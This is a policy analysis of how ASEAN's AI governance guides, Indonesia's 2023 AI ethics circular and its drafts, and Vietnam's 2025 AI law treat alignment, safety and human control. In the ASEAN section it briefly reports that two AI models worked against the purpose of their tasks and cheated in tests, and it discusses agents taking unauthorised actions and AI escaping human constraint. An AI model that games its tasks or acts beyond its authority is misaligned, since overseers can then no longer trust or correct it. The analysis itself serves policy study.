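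ASEAN presents both as ways to "minimise outputs likely to be unsafe". Section 3.3 lists reinforcement learning among the "guardrails" that developers commonly use, and gives better model quality as its benefit. These descriptions are fair but incomplete. The guide acknowledges that researchers still need reliable ways to evaluate and reduce the full range of safety problems, but it emphasises filtering out bad answers. It explains that companies can train a model not to give dangerous instructions, without mentioning that the same training can reward a model for pleasing its judges instead of doing what people want.

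The guide comes closest to that problem under accountability and integrity, though it does not use the word "alignment" there. ASEAN notes that what innovative systems do in the real world can differ from "the original intentions of their creators", which is close to the definition of an alignment failure. The guide proposes dynamic testing, which would help, and "clear, adaptable terms and conditions", which would settle who is responsible but would not change what the system does.

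Section 3.8, the page on safety and alignment research, acknowledges that experts do not yet understand many of these systems' effects and are still debating technical methods to guarantee how they behave. That is a serious admission in a text that governments negotiated. The section then recommends that ASEAN convene researchers and promote the sharing of their work, with national AI safety institutes as natural partners.

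All nine sections use cautious language, and each lists "areas for ASEAN to explore". Most sections other than 3.8 suggest something ASEAN could produce, such as regional benchmarks for testing or guidelines on secure design. The nearest equivalent in 3.8 is a set of regional research priorities. Section 3.8 proposes no funding, but the 2024 guide encouraged governments to fund AI research and support work on AI governance and ethics, so grants were not too sensitive for ASEAN to mention.

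### Counting "alignment"

The word "align" and its derivatives appear 21 times in the 2025 guide, counting the contents page and appendices. Twelve of these uses concern AI systems, and the other nine concern policy alignment or a similar fit between practices and standards.

| Where the word occurs | AI systems | Policies and practices |
|---|---|---|
| Title of section 3.8, printed four times | 4 | 0 |
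| Text of section 3.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Section 2.2 ("value-alignment" and "misalignment") | 2 | 0 |
| Verb forms, such as "align" and "aligned" | 0 | 7 |
| "Alignment" in section 3.3 and the appendix on methods | 0 | 2 |
| **Total** | **12** | **9** |

Sorting the uses required some judgement. For example, in section 3.5, ASEAN recommends benchmarks that "align with the region's characteristics and priorities". The table lists this as a policy use because "align" describes the benchmarks rather than the AI, though the phrase could also be about making AI reflect local values.

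The guide gives AI alignment less attention than the total suggests, because ten of the twelve uses of the word in the AI sense are in section 3.8 or repeat its title. The guide describes ASEAN aligning with global norms and member states aligning on a common approach, but never anyone aligning an AI system. In the AI sense, it uses "alignment" as the name of a research topic rather than for something a company does or fails to do.

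Neither guide defines "alignment". A translator who has used *penyelarasan*, "harmonisation", for the policy sense could easily use it again in section 3.8, where "alignment research" would then mean the study of how to harmonise regulations.

### Human control, one year on

In its 2025 guide, ASEAN reports a "broad consensus" that current technology cannot become fully autonomous and independent of human constraint, although experts disagree about the future. This statement refers to the systems of 2024, so it may be out of date.

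The claim is hard to refute if taken literally. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and OpenAI's o3 worked against the purpose of their tasks, but the testers could have stopped them at any time.

But full escape is an extreme case. Control can fail in smaller ways, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus already counts those failures as a present problem. The guide's timing also looks wrong. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7 in February 2025, a month after the ministers had classed misalignment as a longer-term risk.

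Businesses now also use the kind of "agentic" systems that the guide pictured in the future. On 22 January 2026, Singapore launched a governance framework for companies that use AI agents. *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI (2026)*, a client note by the law firm K&L Gates, describes agents as systems capable of "autonomous reasoning, planning, and action". The framework addresses risks including unauthorised actions and automation bias, according to Computer Weekly's *Singapore debuts world's first governance framework for agentic AI*. If an agent sends a payment without permission, its operator has lost control of something important, even though the agent has not escaped human constraint.

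A government framework shows what officials worry about, not how often it happens, and the models that cheated did so in tests. This evidence does not disprove the guide's statement about full escape, but it does undermine the conclusion readers are likely to draw from that statement, that human control can wait. The three levels in the 2024 guide also fit agents poorly because they suit systems that make one decision at a time. A person can review a loan refusal, but an agent may take hundreds of small steps before there is anything to review.

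### From ASEAN to national governments

The 2025 guide's ideas about control and alignment face several obstacles to becoming national policy. One is that the guide's recommendations are for policymakers at the ASEAN level, and it explicitly leaves out recommendations to national ones. The 2024 guide had a whole chapter for national governments, on subjects such as training workers and supporting start-ups. Between them, the two guides offer a ministry several pages on how to help AI companies find investors and staff, but no advice on what a government should do about misalignment.

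The 2025 guide's conclusion invites member states to apply its recommendations voluntarily. A country can act on some sections without waiting for its neighbours, for example by adopting a common definition of an AI incident. A single government can do much less with Section 3.8, whose main recommendation is to hold regional discussions.

None of the four case studies covers alignment research, so officials cannot see from them what such work looks like in a Southeast Asian institution. Two of them, PhoGPT in Vietnam and ThaiLLM in Thailand, illustrate better data for local-language models. The others are a testing toolkit from Singapore and Accenture's internal programme.

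Finally, the guide gives busy officials a reason to put off work on frontier risks. It describes the six present-day risks as well documented, with known remedies, and treats frontier risks as a future matter. A ministry with a handful of AI staff would naturally start with deepfakes and data protection, and that would be defensible. Governments can go further than the guide, but one that copies its priorities will probably keep the six risks and may well drop the frontier risks.

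### The dispute over voluntary guidance

The case for voluntary guidance rests on the differences between ASEAN's members. A rule that Singapore could enforce next year might have no effect in a country with no agency to apply it. ASEAN's *Joint Media Statement* (2026), from the digital ministers' meeting in Hanoi, reports on a regional project that produced AI recommendations with industry. It describes them as "adaptable guidance rather than prescriptive frameworks", from which each state can choose according to its priorities, institutions and level of technology.

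Voluntary texts are also quick to produce. The 2024 guide proposed an adaptation for generative AI, and ministers adopted one in less than a year. Speed matters because AI changes quickly, and an outdated guide is easier to replace than a treaty.

Soft law does not necessarily leave decisions to companies. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Natorski, 2025) examined AI diplomacy worldwide and found that states keep the decisive role in setting agendas and in negotiating and carrying out non-binding commitments, even where companies and civil society take part. ASEAN governments can give the guides real effect, for example through the terms on which they buy software, but the guides set no penalty for governments that do nothing.

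Some critics accept voluntary guidance only as a start. In *Beyond the Guide*, an article on Fulcrum, a Singapore-based site about Southeast Asian affairs, Ngo Di Lan of the Diplomatic Academy of Vietnam called the 2024 guide "a crucial first step" that might not be enough. Ngo proposed that each ASEAN member appoint an AI ambassador and that governments start talks on a binding treaty or code of conduct for high-risk AI, especially military AI. Ngo conceded that this would be far harder to agree on than a guide, but argued that it was necessary to "mitigate AI's existential risks".

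Ngo's article follows the phrase "existential risks" with a paragraph about autonomous weapons that select and attack targets without meaningful human control, and about wars that might start or escalate by accident. It keeps the term's alarm but applies it to different dangers from those the term usually refers to in AI safety. An accidental war could threaten humanity's survival if it became nuclear, but Ngo does not make that argument. Human control remains central, since the objection to these weapons is that nobody decides whom they kill.

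Ngo's argument concerns both the scope of the 2024 guide and its legal force. The guide covers commercial AI, so it would not apply to autonomous weapons even if all of it were binding.

ASEAN has since shown that it can make binding rules on digital matters. Its members signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila on 14 November 2026, and it takes effect from early 2027 (Cepeda, 2026, *Asean states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*). ASEAN's secretary-general, Kao Kim Hourn, described the pact as legally binding and region-wide, with AI as a particular focus of its cooperation on emerging technologies (Kao, 2026, *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance*).

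The agreement weakens the claim that ASEAN's members are too different for anything but voluntary guidance. But the binding text took several years to negotiate and reflects members' differing readiness, according to CNA's *ASEAN countries sign world's first region-wide digital economy pact* (2026). The pact's possible priority projects include digital payments and electronic trade documents, from which every government can expect to gain. A treaty on autonomous weapons or loss of control would offer no such obvious commercial return. Analysts quoted before the signing in China Daily's *ASEAN urged to gear up for a digital pact* (2026) nevertheless thought the pact's real test would be whether members could respond to the risks of technologies such as AI.

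Both sides lack good evidence on whether organisations follow the guides. Member governments submitted the 2025 case studies, which describe good practice without measuring how common it is. One idea does seem to have reached the market. The 2025 guide compares information about an AI system's safety to "food or ingredient labels", and in June 2026 Singapore was preparing a voluntary "nutrition label" for AI apps (Goh, 2026, *Singapore taking first steps on 'nutrition label' for AI apps*). But much of the guide came from Singapore's own frameworks, so the idea may have started there. Similar labels in Manila or Phnom Penh would be better evidence that regional guidance works.

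### Later ASEAN texts

In 2025 ASEAN also approved a Responsible AI Roadmap that runs to 2030. Kao said it gives member states practical tools for responsible AI. At their January 2026 meeting, the digital ministers noted the progress of a working group on AI governance that builds on both guides. They also adopted ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026), which calls AI a new form of "essential infrastructure".

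The declaration includes a commitment to cooperate on AI by "advancing policy harmonisation and strengthening collective safety efforts", partly through the new ASEAN AI Safety Network. "Harmonisation" is clearer than "alignment" for making rules compatible, and would be easy to translate. But the declaration also drops the AI sense of alignment. It contains no form of "align", nor the words "frontier" and "oversight". The ministers' joint statement from the same meeting uses forms of "align" four times, always about organisations, plans or policies.

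The declaration includes safety as a general aim but omits the earlier guide's account of how an AI system might come to act against people's interests. A three-page declaration cannot repeat everything in a guide of more than fifty pages, though the ministers did include submarine cables, online scams and energy-efficient data centres. The working group may take up the missing ideas.

Several governments have called for more common rules. The Philippines had expressed interest in proposing a regional regulatory framework during its 2026 ASEAN chairmanship, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN Releases Regional Guide on AI Governance and Ethics*. But the AI text that Kao described as under development during the chairmanship was only a leaders' declaration on helping small businesses grow with AI. In June 2026 Indonesia urged members to develop a joint AI governance framework,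 which Astro Awani's Malay-language report, *Indonesia gesa ASEAN bangunkan rangka kerja tadbir urus AI bersama* (2026), calls a *rangka kerja tadbir urus AI*. The report notes that unequal access to AI could deepen existing divides in the region.

*Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore, which follows the Philippines as chair, plans to "align" regional approaches to AI governance. "Align" again refers to policy here, though ASEAN took its heading on alignment research from the Singapore government's framework.

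In a speech in Shanghai in July 2026, Kao went further than any of these texts, warning that AI becomes harder to steer the longer it evolves without universal rules and describing a consensus that AI "must not surpass or replace humans". Neither guide contains such a principle. The 2025 guide states that generative AI systems are not "creative, self-aware, or intelligent", which would make a rule against surpassing humans seem unnecessary. A secretary-general's speech does not commit member governments, and this one leaves open what "surpass" means and who would prevent it.

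## Indonesia's 2023 circular on AI ethics and the rules that followed

Indonesia issued guidance on AI ethics less than two months before ASEAN published its first guide. Budi Arie Setiadi, then the communications minister, signed Circular 9 of 2023 (*Surat Edaran Nomor 9 Tahun 2023 tentang Etika Kecerdasan Artifisial*) on 19 December 2023. The circular is short and not legally binding, and the ministry intended it as a stopgap. Almost three years later, the general rules meant to follow it are still drafts.

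### A letter of guidance

According to Susanto's *Indonesia Regulates the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) for the Digital Industry* (2023), the circular has three parts: ethical values, their implementation, and responsibilities. Budi addressed it to businesses that do AI-based programming and to public and private electronic system operators, according to Antara News, the state news agency. These operators include government agencies and companies that run online services. An earlier version was meant only for the programming businesses, according to Mondaq's *Draft Circular Letter on Ethical Guidelines for Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The final text therefore applies to many organisations that use AI without building it, such as online lenders.

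A circular is an official letter that gives guidance. In *Telaah Untuk Pertanyaan Regulasi Kecerdasan Artifisial*, a set of written answers from the ministry's legal bureau, Nandini explains that Indonesia's 2011 law on legislation does not include circulars in the hierarchy of legal instruments, and that the 2023 circular contains no sanctions. The ministry chose the form because it was quick. Nandini calls soft law a "regulatory shock absorber" for technology that moves faster than legislation. Nandini was answering a student who thought the circular was about the use of AI in universities, and had to correct this first.

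At the launch, Budi pointed out that AI is still subject to existing laws, such as those on electronic transactions and personal data. But a company that obeys those laws and ignores only the circular faces no penalty.

### The nine values

InfoKomputer, an Indonesian technology magazine, printed the circular's main clauses. The English in the table is a gloss, not an official translation.

| Value | English | What organisations should do |
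|---|---|---|
| *Inklusivitas* | Inclusivity | Pay attention to equality, justice and peace, for the common good. |
| *Kemanusiaan* | Humanity | Protect human rights, social relations, beliefs and opinions. |
| *Keamanan* | Security or safety | Pay attention to the security of users and data. |
| *Aksesibilitas* | Accessibility | Give all users equal access, without discrimination. |
| *Transparansi* | Transparency | Be open about the data used, so that nobody misuses it. |
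| *Kredibilitas dan akuntabilitas* | Credibility and accountability | Make sure that the public can trust the information AI produces and that someone answers for it. |
| *Pelindungan data pribadi* | Personal data protection | Protect personal data as the law requires. |
| *Pembangunan dan lingkungan berkelanjutan* | Sustainable development and environment | Weigh the effects on people, the environment and other living things. |
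| *Kekayaan intelektual* | Intellectual property | Follow intellectual property law. |

The circular mentions data more than anything else. Even its transparency principle covers only where a system's data comes from, while the matching principle in the ASEAN guide also covers how the system reaches a decision. The circular's wording is weaker for security than for personal data. Organisations "need to pay attention to" (*perlu memperhatikan*) security, but they "must ensure" (*harus memastikan*) the protection of personal data, which a 2022 law already required.

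### *Keamanan*: safety as the protection of users and data

The value in the circular that comes closest to AI safety is *keamanan*, which can mean safety or security in Indonesian. Under this clause, organisations should "memperhatikan aspek keamanan pengguna dan data yang digunakan" (pay attention to the security of users and of the data in use). They should also guard privacy and personal data and put users' rights first, "sehingga tidak ada pihak yang dirugikan" (so that no party suffers harm). *Keselamatan*, the word in Indonesian law for safety at work and in aviation, does not appear in the clauses that InfoKomputer printed.

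In a note for clients, the law firm AHP (2024) translated the heading as "Safety" but described the value as the security of users and data. A foreign reader who skimmed the headings would think Indonesia had adopted the usual kind of safety principle.

The principle narrows safety to data protection and users' rights. Its phrase about harm could be read more widely, to cover a pedestrian knocked down by a delivery robot, but the sentence presents the absence of harm as the result of protecting privacy, data and users' rights, and the pedestrian is not a user. Other clauses go further and make organisations responsible for preventing racism and "segala bentuk tindakan yang merugikan manusia" (every kind of act that harms people), but this duty is too general for a developer to know what to check.

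### *Pengawasan*: who watches whom

Under the clause on oversight, the government, operators and users carry out oversight to prevent misuse ("Pengawasan dilakukan oleh Pemerintah, penyelenggara, dan pengguna untuk mencegah adanya penyalahgunaan") and uses of AI that break the law.

The circular has largely replaced human oversight of machines with supervision of the people who use them, and it lists the government first among the supervisors. Suppose a lender's model begins to refuse creditworthy applicants from one district because of a fault in its training data. Nobody has misused the model, and perhaps nobody has broken a law, so the supervision clause gives nobody a clear reason to step in.

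The circular lists operators and users as supervisors alongside the state, so "state supervision" would be too simple a label. An operator looking for misuse may well notice other faults too. UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which the ministry used as a reference, also counts public oversight as part of human oversight. But the clauses that InfoKomputer printed don't mention stopping or correcting a system, so an operator who sees a fault has to get the authority to act on it from somewhere else.

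### A limit on what AI may decide

The circular does keep one part of human oversight, a limit on delegating decisions to AI, in its list of responsibilities. It tells organisations to ensure, again using the strong verb, that nobody runs AI as a "penentu kebijakan dan/atau pengambil keputusan yang menyangkut kemanusiaan", a policymaker or decision-maker in matters that concern humanity. The circular makes no exception for cases where human involvement would be slow or expensive, whereas the ASEAN guide lets companies weigh whether it is feasible.

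How much the rule limits AI depends on the word *kemanusiaan*, an abstract noun formed from *manusia* ("human being") that can mean humanity, humaneness or humanitarian concerns. A decision to bomb a village concerns *kemanusiaan* on any reading, but an Indonesian lawyer could argue either way about a refused business loan. If the drafters had written *menyangkut manusia*, "concerning people", the rule would cover the loan and almost everything else that AI decides. Antara repeated the actual wording at the launch without giving an example, and InfoKomputer's text does not define it.

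The rule also does not address rubber stamping, which the ASEAN guide warns against. A judge who accepts every recommendation from a sentencing tool still formally decides each sentence but has given up most of the control over it.

### Unintended behaviour and the clause on risk

No clause that InfoKomputer printed describes an AI system doing something its makers did not intend. The best evidence that the idea was not dropped is the last responsibility listed, which is to pay attention to "manajemen risiko dan manajemen krisis" (risk management and crisis management) when developing AI. A careful developer could take this to include testing for misbehaviour and having a plan for switching the system off.

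The clause allows that reading without requiring it. It lists no risks, and because it applies to development, it may not cover a system that begins to misbehave after release. Under a more specific clause, developers are to share information about their technology to prevent it from harming users, the ministry or the public. This clause can apply even when nobody intends harm, which is the closest the circular comes to AI safety in the broad sense, but it only requires developers to inform people, not to fix anything. The circular therefore still covers some unintended harm, but it leaves out the idea that a system might pursue something other than what people wanted, along with any instruction to check for this.

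### Where the values came from

The ministry announced on 30 August 2023 that it was working on a guideline, which officials presented during the drafting largely as a data issue. *Ministry drafting AI use guidelines to protect personal data*, from Antara News, reports that Nezar Patria, a deputy minister then and now, told a forum on data protection in Bali that developers who scrape the internet for training data must still follow the rules. Safety unsurprisingly ends up meaning data protection when a ministry responsible for data and online services writes the first text on AI.

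By November the draft's principles included transparency, accountability, democracy, security and humanity, according to *Artificial Intelligence Wujud Baru Teknologi* (2023), an issue of the ministry's magazine, Kominfo Next. The ministry invited outside groups to comment on 27 November. The circular that Budi signed three weeks later does not list democracy among its values. The magazine was published before the signing, so it does not explain the change.

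Nezar named UNESCO's recommendation as the government's reference, and the circular echoes it in its unusual mention of peace and its concern for other living things. UNESCO's principle of safety and security distinguishes unwanted harms from vulnerability to attack. Under its principle of human oversight, life-and-death decisions should not normally be left to AI. The circular's limit on decisions concerning humanity probably comes from the oversight principle, but the circular does not keep the distinction between safety and security. Nezar's list of what Indonesia took from UNESCO included *keamanan*, proportionality, culture and sustainability, but not human oversight. Indonesia has stayed close to UNESCO since, and in 2024 became the first ASEAN member to complete the organisation's AI readiness assessment, as noted in Antara News' *Indonesia's AI policies align with global trends, observer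 says* (2026).

The ministry had also encountered the idea of misaligned AI. Nezar attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, seven weeks before the circular was signed. Indonesia joined the summit's declaration, which warns of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An article in Kominfo Next summarises the declaration as four principles: AI must be safe (*aman*), human-centric, trustworthy and responsible. It does not mention the warning about control.

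In the same article, Indonesia asks others to prioritise *keamanan AI* that guarantees the integrity, confidentiality and availability of data. Those are the three standard goals of information security, so the article presents a summit on AI safety to Indonesian readers as a matter of AI security. The magazine also mentions risks that cannot be predicted, but attributes them to a lack of confidence, planning and good intentions among the people who use AI. One of Indonesia's three appeals at the summit was that nobody should use AI intending to cause harm.

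The ministry had come across the idea, which makes "dropped" a fairer description than it would otherwise be. However, the staff who wrote the clauses may have worked from UNESCO's text and never read the declaration.

### AI ethics based on Pancasila

Pancasila, "five principles", is Indonesia's state philosophy and part of the preamble to its constitution. The principles are belief in one God, a just and civilised humanity, national unity, democracy guided by deliberation, and social justice. The clauses of the circular that InfoKomputer printed do not mention Pancasila, but they share some of its vocabulary. They use *kemanusiaan*, "humanity", which is the first word of Pancasila's second principle, and the clause on inclusivity mentions *keadilan*, "justice". An Indonesian official would use such words anyway, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence.

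The draft presidential regulation on AI ethics, which is meant to strengthen the circular, makes Pancasila explicit. Fitrianggraeni and Putri, of the Jakarta law firm Anggraeni and Partners, describe Pancasila as the draft's main moral foundation, named in the preamble alongside human rights, social justice and human dignity. In a companion note on the draft roadmap, they write that AI use should stay "aligned with Pancasila values and national interests".

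That resembles value alignment, but it applies to the *use* of the technology, which people can regulate without changing the model. It is also more definite than much of the English-language literature, where researchers often leave open whose values a system should follow. Pancasila gives an answer that every Indonesian schoolchild has learned. Fitrianggraeni and Putri come closer to the technical sense of alignment when they write of integrating social justice and national unity into the algorithms themselves, though their source is a 2025 article on the metaethics of AI policy in an Indonesian philosophy journal, not the draft regulation.

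Anyone who tried to build such a system would soon have to choose between the principles. A user in Papua might ask a chatbot for the best arguments for independence. National unity is a reason for the chatbot to decline or steer the user away, while the circular's value of humanity, which protects each person's opinions, is a reason for it to answer. The five principles don't settle the matter, so someone at the ministry or the company would have to decide. The developers would then still face the ordinary alignment problem of getting the model to follow that decision.

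Any influence that Universitas Gadjah Mada (UGM) in Yogyakarta had on the circular's approach is hard to trace. The ministry's magazine reports that officials consulted academics but does not name them. Nezar spoke at the university on 16 November 2023, while the circular was in draft, at a seminar on disinformation and vulnerable groups. Iradat Wirid, a researcher at the university's Center for Digital Society, later welcomed the social dimension of the government's roadmap, telling UGM's news service that it no longer treats AI solely as a driver of technology and the economy. That comment concerns a document published after the circular and does not show that the university supplied the ideas.

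### Binding rules for particular businesses

The first binding rules apply to particular kinds of business. A guide to Indonesia's AI rules by the American law firm Morrison Foerster lists a ministerial regulation in force since 22 October 2025. The regulation requires AI programming businesses to have internal policies on data and AI ethics, to employ people with certain skills, and to report to the ministry every year on data management, security and governance.

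A trade regulation followed in June 2026. It requires online sellers to tell consumers when AI recommends or promotes goods, and shopping platforms to offer a way to complain about AI-generated information or have it corrected. This gives consumers a small degree of oversight over individual outputs, but it gives nobody the power to switch the system off.

Indonesia's financial regulator, OJK, issued guidance to banks in April 2025 that mentions human oversight by name and also covers reliability and the risks of faulty models. OJK calls the guidance a minimum benchmark. Banks have long had to check the models they use to estimate credit losses, which probably made the idea of human oversight easier to accept in banking than in a ministry of communications.

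### Two presidential regulations, still unfinished

Two presidential regulations are to set the general rules, one on the national AI roadmap for 2026–2029 and one on AI ethics. Officials have repeatedly missed their target dates for issuing them. A New Zealand government report, MFAT's *Indonesia's National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), expected a presidential regulation as early as the end of that year. In January 2025 the new communications minister, Meutya Hafid, promised a draft within three months, according to Juwita's *ASEAN expands AI guide to address deepfakes, other risks* (2025). By August officials had held about 21 meetings with seven working groups in six weeks and hoped to finish in September, according to VOI's *Draft Roadmap And Perpres AI Completed*. In October they moved the date to early 2026.

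Reuters' *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programmes* (2026) reports that the roadmap regulation was awaiting President Prabowo Subianto's signature in June 2026. Antara News' *Indonesia urges strict AI risk mitigation in finance, healthcare* (2026) reports that the government was still drafting both the roadmap and the ethics rules at the end of October. The circular therefore remains the only general text on AI ethics, and it is still voluntary.

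The roadmap, which grew out of a white paper that the ministry released for public comment in August 2025, is mainly a plan for using and funding AI. *White paper on the National Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2026), an entry in the OECD's policy database, lists the risks as algorithmic bias, privacy violations, data security problems and misuse. The principles include human oversight throughout an AI system's life, so the idea that the circular replaced has returned, at least in name. Heru Sutadi, who heads an Indonesian technology institute, told Antara News that human oversight was part of the country's direction but that technical standards and audits still needed work. Without them, it is hard to verify that human oversight is taking place.

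A draft regulation accompanying the roadmap would require government bodies to report AI risks. Reuters lists misuse of biometrics, intellectual property violations and deepfakes as examples. The roadmap also includes AI to monitor kitchen hygiene in Prabowo's free-meals programme, where tens of thousands of children suffered food poisoning in 2025. Failure to detect a contaminated kitchen would fit none of the examples Reuters lists, though officials could still report it if they interpreted the requirement broadly.

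### Safety, control and alignment in the drafts

The ethics draft is the clearest advance on the circular. Its background note, as quoted by Nandini, refers to "keselamatan (safety) dan keamanan (security)", and the English in brackets prevents the confusion that *keamanan* alone would cause. *AI rules pushed to 2026 as Indonesian government charts next move* (Juwita, 2025) reports Meutya as saying in October 2025 that the government had decided to put ethics, safety and security first. Indonesia has therefore reversed the narrowing of 2023 in its wording.

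The substance of the rules has also changed somewhat. Fitrianggraeni and Putri describe three levels of risk, "unacceptable", high and low, which determine how much oversight and legal intervention a system gets. Companies would have to run stress tests and report incidents, either of which could reveal unintended behaviour. They would also fill in a questionnaire on how they detect bias, explain decisions and protect privacy, but a regulator could not learn from the answers whether anyone can stop the system.

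None of these accounts mentions loss of control or the alignment of AI systems, but they are short summaries of long drafts, so the omission is only weak evidence about the regulations themselves. "Alignment" in the policy sense, which does not concern a machine's goals, is common. In *Urgensi Pengaturan Peta Jalan Artificial Intelligence di Indonesia*, a briefing from parliament's research service, Budiman (2026) lists *menyelaraskan regulasi* (bringing regulations into line) as one purpose of the roadmap. Nandini uses the English noun in an Indonesian sentence, writing that the circular ensures "alignment internal", meaning that staff act consistently.

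Officials' speeches have gone further than the texts. Meutya met Yoshua Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, in June 2026 and stressed the need for regulation to reduce risk, according to CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bertemu 'Bapak AI' Dunia, Ini yang Dibahas* (2026). Antara News' *AI Roadmap designed for 5-year period to track tech change* (2026) quotes Nezar as saying in September that generative AI had produced "unexpected and unimaginable consequences, even for its own developers". His remark is much nearer to the safety researchers' concern than anything in the circular.

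In October Meutya also backed "safety by design", in which developers build in protection from the start. But CNN Indonesia's *Menkomdigi Bicara Perlindungan Anak di Tengah Laju Perkembangan AI* (2026) reported that week on *keselamatan anak*, the safety of children. So the clearer word, *keselamatan*, is coming into use for a familiar danger that voters care about.

### Decree or law

Even a signed presidential regulation would have limited force. Juwita explains that only laws, not presidential regulations, can impose penalties, so misuse of AI would still fall under the statutes on electronic transactions and personal data. Heru, quoted in the same article, would prefer a dedicated AI law. In September 2026, The Jakarta Post's editorial *Safeguarding Indonesia's AI future* (2026) called decrees "fundamentally insufficient" for such a consequential technology.

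In 2023 Budi described the circular as a bridge to a comprehensive law and spoke of working on one with parliament. The ministry's plans have since become more modest. When the student asked whether the ministry would amend the electronic transactions law or push for a new AI law, Nandini said it had no plan to amend the existing law and was drafting the two presidential regulations. Nezar defends the slow pace by arguing that the government must map developments before it regulates, or the rules will be too burdensome. That is a reasonable argument against a detailed statute, but a less convincing reason to leave a voluntary letter from 2023 in place, since Nandini justified the letter by how quickly it could be issued.

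AI agents may be the first test of which idea of safety the new rules adopt. In October 2026 Nezar warned that in banking, an error by an agent with the authority to act and decide could have "fatal consequences", including heavy losses and economic chaos. Two weeks later CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that the ministry was preparing regulation against attacks by AI agents, with help from the national cyber agency. The cyber agency can help keep a hostile agent out of a bank, but if the bank's own agent makes an error, an employee has to notice in time and have the authority to stop the agent.

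## Vietnam's 2025 Law on Artificial Intelligence

Indonesia's general rules on AI are still drafts, but Vietnam's National Assembly passed the *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), or Law on Artificial Intelligence, on 10 December 2025. It took effect on 1 March 2026. One of its principles is that people must keep control over every decision and behaviour of an AI system. This principle is broader than anything in the ASEAN guides or the Indonesian circular, and it is part of a binding law. The law's detailed duties are much narrower, and they leave out most of what an October 2025 draft would have required of companies that make general-purpose models.

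### Who has to do what

The law assigns duties by role. For an AI tool that reads X-rays, the firm that trains it is the developer, the company that sells it under its own brand is the provider, and the hospital is the deployer. A doctor who relies on the output is a user, and the patient is an "affected person".

Before a system goes into use, its provider classifies it as high-, medium- or low-risk. A high-risk system can do significant damage to life, health, people's rights, public or national interests, or national security. A medium-risk system may confuse or manipulate people who don't realise that they are dealing with AI or something AI made. All other systems are low-risk. Providers of high- and medium-risk systems must report the classification to the Ministry of Science and Technology.

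Most of the duties concern high-risk systems. Providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs and design the system so that people can monitor it and intervene. They also need a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets these requirements. An independent body assesses some systems, and providers may assess the others themselves. Deployers must use the system for its intended purpose, monitor it and preserve people's ability to intervene. For medium-risk systems, the main duty is transparency, such as telling users that they are talking to a machine and labelling deepfakes. Providers and deployers of low-risk systems have to explain themselves only if the authorities ask after signs of a violation or of harm to someone's rights.

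The rules on serious incidents apply to systems at every risk level, so a provider can't avoid them by classifying a dangerous system as low-risk. A serious incident is an event that causes or threatens significant damage to life, health, human rights, property, cybersecurity, public order or the environment, or that disrupts information systems important to national security. When one occurs, developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, who can also order a suspension or recall.

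Under Article 29, the deployer of a high-risk AI system must pay compensation for harm the system causes, even if everyone managed and used it correctly. The deployer can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to that. There are exceptions for emergencies and for harm that victims deliberately caused. This is one of the law's most useful rules for AI safety, because it gives a deployer such as a hospital a reason to ask about unintended behaviour before it buys a system.

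### The exemption for defence and security

Article 1 excludes AI activities that serve only "quốc phòng, an ninh, cơ yếu" (defence, security and government ciphers). So if police used a camera network both to fine drivers and to look for threats to the state, the law would probably still apply to it. The October draft had a separate clause on systems with both civil and security uses, but the final text omits it.

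The exemption still covers autonomous weapons and surveillance tools built purely for state security, where a loss of human control could do great damage. The law can nevertheless help fund these systems, because Article 22 sets up a national AI development fund whose purposes include defence and security.

### What came from the European Union

The law firm Rajah & Tann Asia describes many of the law's concepts as "lifted" from the European Union's AI Act of 2024 (*New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, 2026). Both laws distinguish providers from deployers, increase their duties with the level of risk, and require a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes into use. Both also exempt systems used only for defence or national security.

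The two laws differ more on human oversight. Article 14 of the EU Act lists what a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to do, including overriding its output and halting it with a stop button or a similar procedure. It also covers people's tendency to trust a machine too much. Vietnam's Article 14 has one line on the subject, which requires providers to ensure "khả năng giám sát và can thiệp của con người" (people's ability to monitor and intervene) and does not mention stopping the system.

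Vietnam's principle of human control covers all AI systems within the law's scope, whereas the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for high-risk systems. EU influence therefore does not explain the Vietnamese principle.

### *Kiểm soát*: control or oversight?

The principle in Article 4(2) requires "sự kiểm soát và khả năng can thiệp của con người" (human control and the ability to intervene) over "mọi quyết định và hành vi" (every decision and behaviour) of AI systems. *Hành vi* is also the usual legal word for a person's conduct, and the heading of Article 7 uses it for acts the law forbids people to commit. The word suits AI agents, which take actions as well as answer questions.

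The main term differs between two English translations, VGP's *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) and the National Assembly's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) as translated by LuatVietnam, a legal database. VGP is the government's news portal, but the law makes no provision for an authoritative English text, so the Vietnamese wording should decide any dispute.

| Clause | Vietnamese | VGP | LuatVietnam |
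|---|---|---|---|
| 4(2), principle for all AI systems | *kiểm soát* | oversight | control |
| 7(4), ban on disabling human mechanisms | *giám sát* | oversight | supervision |
| 7(4), the same ban | *kiểm soát* | control | control |
| 14(1)(d), design of high-risk systems | *giám sát* | oversight | supervision |
| 14(1)(b), data for high-risk systems | *phù hợp* | alignment | suitability |

In Vietnamese, the principle in Article 4 requires human control, while the duty on providers in Article 14 requires only monitoring and the ability to intervene. VGP's English translation uses "human oversight" in both articles, as well as in Article 7, so its readers could reasonably assume that Article 14 puts the Article 4 principle into practice.

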